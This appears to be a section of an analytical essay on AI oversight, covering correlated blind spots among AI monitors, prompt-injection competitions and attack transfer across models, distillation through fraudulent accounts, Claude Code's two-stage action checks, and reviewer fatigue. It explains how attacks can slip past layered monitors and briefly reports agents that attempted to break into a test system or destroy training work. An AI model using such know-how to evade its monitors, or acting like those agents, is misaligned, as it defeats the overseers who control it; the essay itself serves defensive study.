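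### A claim that voting survives a correlation of 0.99

The old assumption also appears in recent work on AI agents. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a preprint from the company Lyzr, propose having several models do each small task and vote on the result. Their target is 3.4 errors per million. They say that with 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, the system could tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

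That claim conflicts with the upper limit on the error rate that they derive themselves. With individual error rate *p* and correlation ρ, the limit is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

The second term represents the cases in which all the agents succeed or fail together, so voting can't correct their errors. With *p* at 5% and a correlation of 0.1, this term alone is 0.5%, or 5,000 errors per million. That is a tenth of one agent's error rate, but about 1,500 times the target. At a correlation of 0.99, the term is 4.95%, so voting would offer almost no guaranteed improvement.

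The mistake seems to be in the last step of the algebra. Solving the limit for ρ should give the largest correlation that meets the target, but the published formula gives 1 minus that number. With 13 agents, that correlation should be about 0.00005. With 11, even independent voters would make about 5.8 errors per million, which is above the target.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 when they used different model families. At that correlation, their formula guarantees an error rate of no more than about 0.4%. The true rate could be lower, but the formula can't support a claim of 3.4 errors per million. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

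### Monitors from different developers

Using monitors from different companies tends to reduce the correlation between their errors, but often only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective size of only 1.93 independent judges, smaller than that of the full panel of nine.

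Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why the benefit can be small. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the rate of joint errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using models from different developers can reduce only the second term. With one way of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both changes were small compared with the variation between individual pairs, whose joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

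The running example gives a similar result. Two monitors that each miss 70% of threats will both miss 56.6% at a correlation of 0.36 and 54.5% at 0.26. If the operator keeps the higher correlation but replaces one monitor with a model that misses 60% of threats, both miss 50.1%. For a pair of weak monitors, switching to a somewhat better model can therefore help more than switching to one from a different developer. Diversity helps more in larger groups. When the operator averages ten monitors' scores, the same fall in correlation makes them equivalent to 3.0 independent monitors instead of 2.4.

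Different models are still better than repeated runs of the same one. Chen compared three answers from a single strong model with one answer each from three different models of similar quality, and the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When the models differed in quality, majority voting usually did worse than the best model alone, because weaker models could outvote it. If the operator acts on any single alert, a weak monitor can't outvote a strong one, but it can add false alarms.

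Gorbett and colleagues also tried probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Almost all of that improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. Using a probe also requires access to a model's internals, which many companies don't give their customers.

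### Monitors that read different evidence

Giving monitors different evidence deals with the blind spot more directly. Suppose ten monitors share the 20% blind spot and together catch 79.3% of bad acts. An eleventh monitor of the same kind raises that only to 79.5%. One that reads a different record, and whose misses are independent of theirs, raises it to 85.5%. It also catches just 30% of bad acts on its own, but it can catch some of the acts in the blind spot.

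In the study of planted agent faults, the researchers added nine measures of the content an agent was handling, including a simple word-based check for irrelevant material. Detection rose from 27% to 58% for content faults and from 74% to 79% for faults that changed behaviour. A different way of combining the same evidence raised detection of content faults only to 45%, so the benefit also depends on how the operator uses the new information.

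*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same evidence failed together, and that counting sources worked better than counting votes. An operator could treat the agent's written record, the network traffic and the changed files as three separate sources. Three alerts from monitors that all read the written record might then count as one source, while one alert from the record and another from the network traffic would count as two.

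Some of these checks don't need a language model. A fixed rule can block payments above a limit or stop an agent from reaching an unapproved address, and it won't share a language model's misunderstanding of a sentence. Rules catch only what somebody thought to write down, but they are useful here because their blind spots are likely to differ from a language model's. For example, an ordinary security alert caught the AISI test agent that was trying to get into the system testing it.

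### Measuring joint misses

An operator can look for a shared blind spot by planting bad acts and counting how many get past every monitor. If it plants 200 and the ten monitors in the running example are independent, about six should get past all of them. With the 20% blind spot, about 41 should, a difference too large to be chance. The same test shows how many acts each monitor was the only one to catch, which is a better guide to its value than its detection rate. The operator should also look at what the acts missed by every monitor have in common, since that may reveal what kind of evidence is missing.

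If the monitors together catch every one of 300 planted acts, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 1%. Testing is not a feasible way to confirm extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not show separately written programs to be independent at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Most AI monitors are so far below that level that a few hundred planted acts would still be very informative.

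Without planted acts, the operator can still learn something when monitors disagree. If two monitors give opposite verdicts on the same command, at least one must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to a whole test. In a small example with 25 comparisons, the pattern of disagreement alone proved that at least one of two judges was less than 50% accurate on some type of answer, but not which judge. Agreement doesn't show whether the judges are accurate, because both may be making the same mistake.

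Shared errors are a problem for systems that call a person only when the monitors disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines this risk in sorting possible network intrusions, where AI agents that wrongly agree can keep a case from reaching a human reviewer. Reviewers could find some of these errors if they were also sent a random sample of the unanimous cases.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. An operator might similarly ask its monitors whether an agent had permission for an action and, separately, whether it lacked permission. The method misses models that are consistently wrong, such as those that reject the true claim and accept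 the false one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the set of claims.

Planted acts can reveal those consistent mistakes, but only if the testers think to include the right kind. If the people who write the tests also designed the monitors, they may overlook the same threats in both. It would be better to have a separate team write some of the tests, and to add new ones whenever an incident reveals a kind of act that nobody had planted.

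## Does running many AI agents dilute risk?

A heron that eats one fish from a shoal of a thousand leaves 999 alive. An operator with a thousand AI agents gets that protection only if the attacker can strike no more than a few of them, and some attacks on software take no more effort against a million targets than against one. An agent can also be the source of the harm, in which case the other agents make it harder to find. And an attacker may go after the monitors instead of the agents.

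### Agents as targets

Suppose an attacker needs a day to prepare a convincing fake email for each agent and gives up after ten days. If a company runs 100 agents and the attacker picks ten at random, each agent has a 10% chance of being a target. With 1,000 agents, the chance falls to 1%, through the same dilution that protects fish in a shoal.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes targeted attacks like this one, which take effort for each victim, from scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many victims there are. A malicious instruction on a public web page is scalable, because posting it takes the same effort whether ten agents read it or ten million. If it works on 1% of agents, each agent that reads it has a 1% risk, however many others there are.

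The chance that at least one agent falls grows with the number of agents. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of falling, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But agents built on the same model may fall together. The table compares three fleets of 100 agents, assuming that agents built on the same model always fall together and agents built on different models fall independently.

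| Fleet of 100 agents | Chance that any agent falls | Average number that fall when any do |
|---|---|---|
| All fall independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Five models, 20 copies of each | 4.9% | 20 |
| 100 copies of one model | 1% | 100 |

All three fleets lose one agent per attack on average. If a single compromised agent can leak the company's master password, the independent fleet is the most dangerous. The single-model fleet is the most dangerous if the company can survive losing a few agents but not all of them. An attacker who can keep trying new tricks, each with a 1% chance of working, has an even chance of compromising the whole single-model fleet within 69 tries.

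Real copies don't behave identically, because a model's output varies from run to run and each agent has a different task. This variation may protect some copies from a trick, but it also makes the trick very likely to work on at least one. If a trick works on each copy half the time, independently, it will work on at least one of ten copies 99.9% of the time.

Attackers also have to make a profit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses this to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite careless habits. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. AI may weaken this protection by making such research cheap.

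The same reasoning suggests that a widely used model will attract more attacks. If a trick costs $10,000 to develop, works on 1% of agents and earns $100 from each agent it works on, the attacker must try it on 10,000 agents to break even. Large groups of prey can attract predators too, but a predator that finds a large shoal can eat only a limited number of fish.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

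The protection an operator gets from mixing models depends on how often an attack on one model also works on another. Two public competitions have measured how often this happens.

In the first competition, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed repeatedly. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

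Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, and the paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones.

The second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), involved about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a code file. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful without revealing this in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

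The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

An operator that adds a weaker model to a fleet of strong ones gains little protection, because many attacks that work on the strong models will also work on the weaker one. The weaker model will also be vulnerable to attacks that the strong ones resist. Mixing models of similar strength should help more, but attacks still transfer between them.

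These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which makes attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would. Attacks did not always work again when repeated on the same model, although those on the Claude and GPT models did at least half the time.

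The models in both competitions are now old, and a newer test gives a different picture of how much models in the same family share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 72 attack scenarios that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried ten times each on later models. With no extra safeguards, the attacks worked 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models, but 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can evidently remove weaknesses from one model to the next, so an attack that works on one model may fail on later models in the same family. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, which covered only attacks developed against one of its own models.

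### One bad agent in a thousand

When the threat is one of the operator's own agents, dilution protects that agent in the same way it protects a fish in a shoal. Suppose one of 1,000 agents has started to misbehave, and the operator has time to audit 20, chosen at random. The chance that the bad agent is among them is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the operator doubles the number of agents without doing more audits, the chance falls to 1%.

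If 50 of the 1,000 agents share the fault, the auditors have a much better chance. Each audit misses all 50 about 95% of the time, so the chance of picking at least one is roughly

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The operator would need 950 audits to have a 95% chance of picking at least one bad agent if only one is bad, but fewer than 60 if 50 are.

That improvement comes from the number of bad agents, so 50 unrelated faults would raise the chance just as much. Similarity helps after a bad agent is found. If the 50 faults are unrelated, 20 audits find one bad agent on average, and the other 49 keep running. If all 50 agents have the same fault, for example from a shared set of instructions, finding one lets the operator correct them all. The same 20 audits would then lead to about 32 corrected agents on average, instead of one.

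Similar agents also give auditors more runs to examine. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 runs probably won't appear in the records of an agent with 100 runs. A thousand copies of that agent produce 100,000 runs, in which the fault should appear about ten times.

Similarity among agents makes a shared fault easier to detect, because an auditor needs to see it only once and every agent that has it is another chance to see it. Similarity among monitors has the opposite effect, because an operator adds monitors so that some will catch what others miss, and monitors with the same blind spot will all miss the same problems. An operator would therefore like its agents to fail in the same way and its monitors to fail in different ways. However, testers can find a fault that all the monitors share by testing any one of them, provided they think of the right test.

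If each bad agent that escapes correction does the same damage, a fault shared by fifty agents is still worse than a single bad agent, even though auditors find it far more easily. After 20 audits, the single bad agent leaves 0.98 units of damage on average, and the fifty with a shared fault leave about 18.

All these figures assume that auditors always recognise a bad agent when they examine one. If they recognise only 30% of the bad agents they examine, the chance of finding the lone one drops to 0.6%, and the chance of finding at least one of the 50 drops to about 26%. If they never recognise the fault, more audits won't help.

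### Twenty-four thousand accounts

One case shows misbehaviour that is almost invisible in any single place. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models' abilities on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says these companies used fraudulent accounts.

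| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |

The three figures add up to about 16.5 million, which matches Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged only about 700 exchanges. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

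Auditing random accounts would have been a weak defence, even with this many bad ones, because a typical prompt looked like one an ordinary customer might send. It asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The evidence was that hundreds of accounts together sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times.

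The copiers' similarity therefore exposed them. Moonshot used a wider variety of account types, and its campaign was harder for Anthropic to recognise as a single operation. Varying the accounts can hide only so much, because anyone trying to copy one particular skill has to keep asking for it.

The accounts belonged to customers, but a single operator's AI agents could split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces in the same way.

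Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At its peak, the operation sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged around 850 a day, more than the average account in the earlier campaigns sent in total. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The operation seems to have relied more on having replacement accounts ready than on keeping each account inconspicuous.

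Copiers can also spread their activity across several AI companies. In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say the campaigns did this so that no single company would detect them. They advise model developers and cloud providers to compare activity across organisations, which is a form of pooled alerts. None of these reports includes the copiers' side, and outsiders can't check the attributions, but the basic lesson about detection would hold whoever was behind the accounts.

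### Monitors as targets

An attacker who expects a monitor to block an action may try to deceive or disable the monitor. Suppose the attacker has taken over two of an operator's ten monitors. If the operator picks one monitor at random to check each action, a harmful action is assigned to a compromised monitor 20% of the time. If the operator picks two at random and lets either one block the action, both are compromised only 2.2% of the time. Spreading the checks works well here because the attacker controls only a few of the monitors.

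If all the monitors are copies of one model, a trick that fools one may fool them all. Suppose three monitors check each action and a trick has a 10% chance of fooling any given monitor. The trick gets past all three 0.1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, which is no better than using one monitor.

Extra monitors protect an operator when an attack has to get past all of them. But if the three monitors each guard a different agent, the attacker needs to fool only one to get a harmful action through, so each added monitor is another weak point. The chance that at least one of the three fails is 27% if their failures are independent.

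Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses two checks with different inputs, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One scans incoming material, such as web pages and files, for hidden instructions. The other judges the agent's actions before they happen. It receives what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the incoming material or the agent's own explanations.

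A hidden instruction that takes over the agent therefore never reaches the second check, and the agent can't persuade that check to approve a bad action. To succeed, an attack has to get past the first check and then make the agent do something that looks like what the user wanted. Anthropic considers this much harder than beating either check alone, which is plausible, but doesn't say how often attacks beat both.

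Hiding information from a monitor limits what it can detect. If the agent is about to delete a job that the user never named, the second check can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Another problem arises when one agent gives work to another, because the receiving agent gets its orders as if they came from the user. A monitor that watches only the receiving agent would treat everything that agent does as authorized. Anthropic's check therefore looks at the work both when an agent hands it over and when the results come back.

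In a two-week test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The check on actions missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

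### A hundred false alarms

Monitors usually leave the final decision to a person, whose attention also gets diluted. Suppose one of 10,000 runs is bad, where a run is one task by one agent. A monitor from the running example, which reports 30% of threats and 1% of harmless events, will raise about 100 false alarms and on average 0.3 true ones. Most of the time, the reviewer will check about a hundred alerts, and none of them will be for the bad run.

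Suppose the operator handles 10,000 runs a day and the reviewer can investigate 50 alerts. The bad run has a 30% chance of causing an alert, and the reviewer has about a 50% chance of getting to that alert, so the overall chance of discovery is 15%. If the operator grows to 100,000 runs a day, ten of them bad, there will be about 1,000 alerts and the reviewer will reach only one in twenty. Each bad run then has a 1.5% chance of discovery, a tenth of what it was before, even though the share of bad runs is the same and the monitor is no worse.

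Axelsson (2000) worked through the same problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If we treat every ten records as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would still raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

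For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be a hundred times lower, at 0.001%. The detection rate makes much less difference. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's usefulness.

He also doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every true one. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting the alarm at that rate.

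AI monitors can do much better than the running example. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions in Claude Code, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could easily be half that or nearly twice it. If the same rates applied to whole runs, and one run in 10,000 were bad, the monitor would raise about 40 false alarms and 0.83 true ones on average per 10,000 runs. About 2% of alarms would be true, as in Axelsson's office.

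The low false alarm rate comes from checking in two stages. A quick first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of bad ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets some bad actions through. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The system asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

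### What reviewers miss

The best recent evidence on tired reviewers comes from Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands one at a time. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them programming work. In each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

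The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They also had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests, but most of those are surely harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read them.

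Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. We calculate from the published counts that adding the human testers as a second watcher would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have stopped about 16. The gain is very small for an interruption at every command, though Anthropic was studying its own product and has an interest in the result. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

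When people tire like this, a more sensitive monitor can make an operator less safe. Suppose a reviewer recognises 17% of the real threats reported to them when alerts are few and 5% when alerts are constant. If a monitor reports 30% of threats and raises few alerts, the reviewer stops 5.1% of all threats. If a more sensitive monitor reports 60% but raises alerts constantly, the reviewer stops only 3%. The reviewer's rates come from permission requests, and people investigating alerts may do better because they expect trouble.

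*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument with a model of a reviewer who gets five requests a day from one system and 500 from another, but it does not test real reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work, and that most experiments use artificial tasks.

An operator might not notice the problem, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them, and notes that it can begin long before any failure gets through. Reviewers keep approving requests, and their approvals are nearly always correct as long as almost all of the requests are harmless.

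### Who bears the loss

Dilution benefits a fish because a heron is less likely to eat that particular fish in a larger shoal. An operator of AI agents bears the loss whichever agent is compromised. If an attacker compromises one agent per attack, the operator loses one agent whether it runs ten or 10,000. If the attack works on 1% of all agents, the operator loses 0.1 agents on average in a fleet of ten and 100 in a fleet of 10,000.

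One agent can also do far more than its share of the damage, because it can lose whatever it has access to, while a fish can lose only its own life. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. An automatic check stopped it.

An operator can benefit from dilution by dividing that access among its agents. Suppose a company holds 100,000 customer records, and an attacker who compromises an agent steals every record the agent can reach. The table compares an attack that can reach only one agent with an attack that can be copied freely and works 1% of the time.

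| Arrangement | Records lost if the attacker compromises one agent | Average loss from the copied attack | Chance that the copied attack takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the records | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 independent agents, each with all the records | 100,000 | 63,000 | 63% |
| 100 independent agents, each with 1,000 records | 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 0% |
| 100 copies that fall together, each with 1,000 records | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

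Adding agents without dividing the records is by far the worst choice, because each new agent is another way into all the records. Dividing the records cuts the loss from a limited attack by 99%. Against an attack that the attacker can copy, dividing them doesn't lower the average loss compared with a single agent, but it can prevent a total loss if the attack doesn't compromise every agent. It may also deter some targeted attackers. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, they need a few victims of visibly high value to make their effort worthwhile.

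The company's customers are more like the fish. If an attacker can rob only ten of a million customers, each has a one in 100,000 chance of being a victim, and each becomes safer as more people sign up. The company still has to answer to all ten victims. If the attacker can repeat the attack on every account and it works on 1% of them, 10,000 customers will be robbed.
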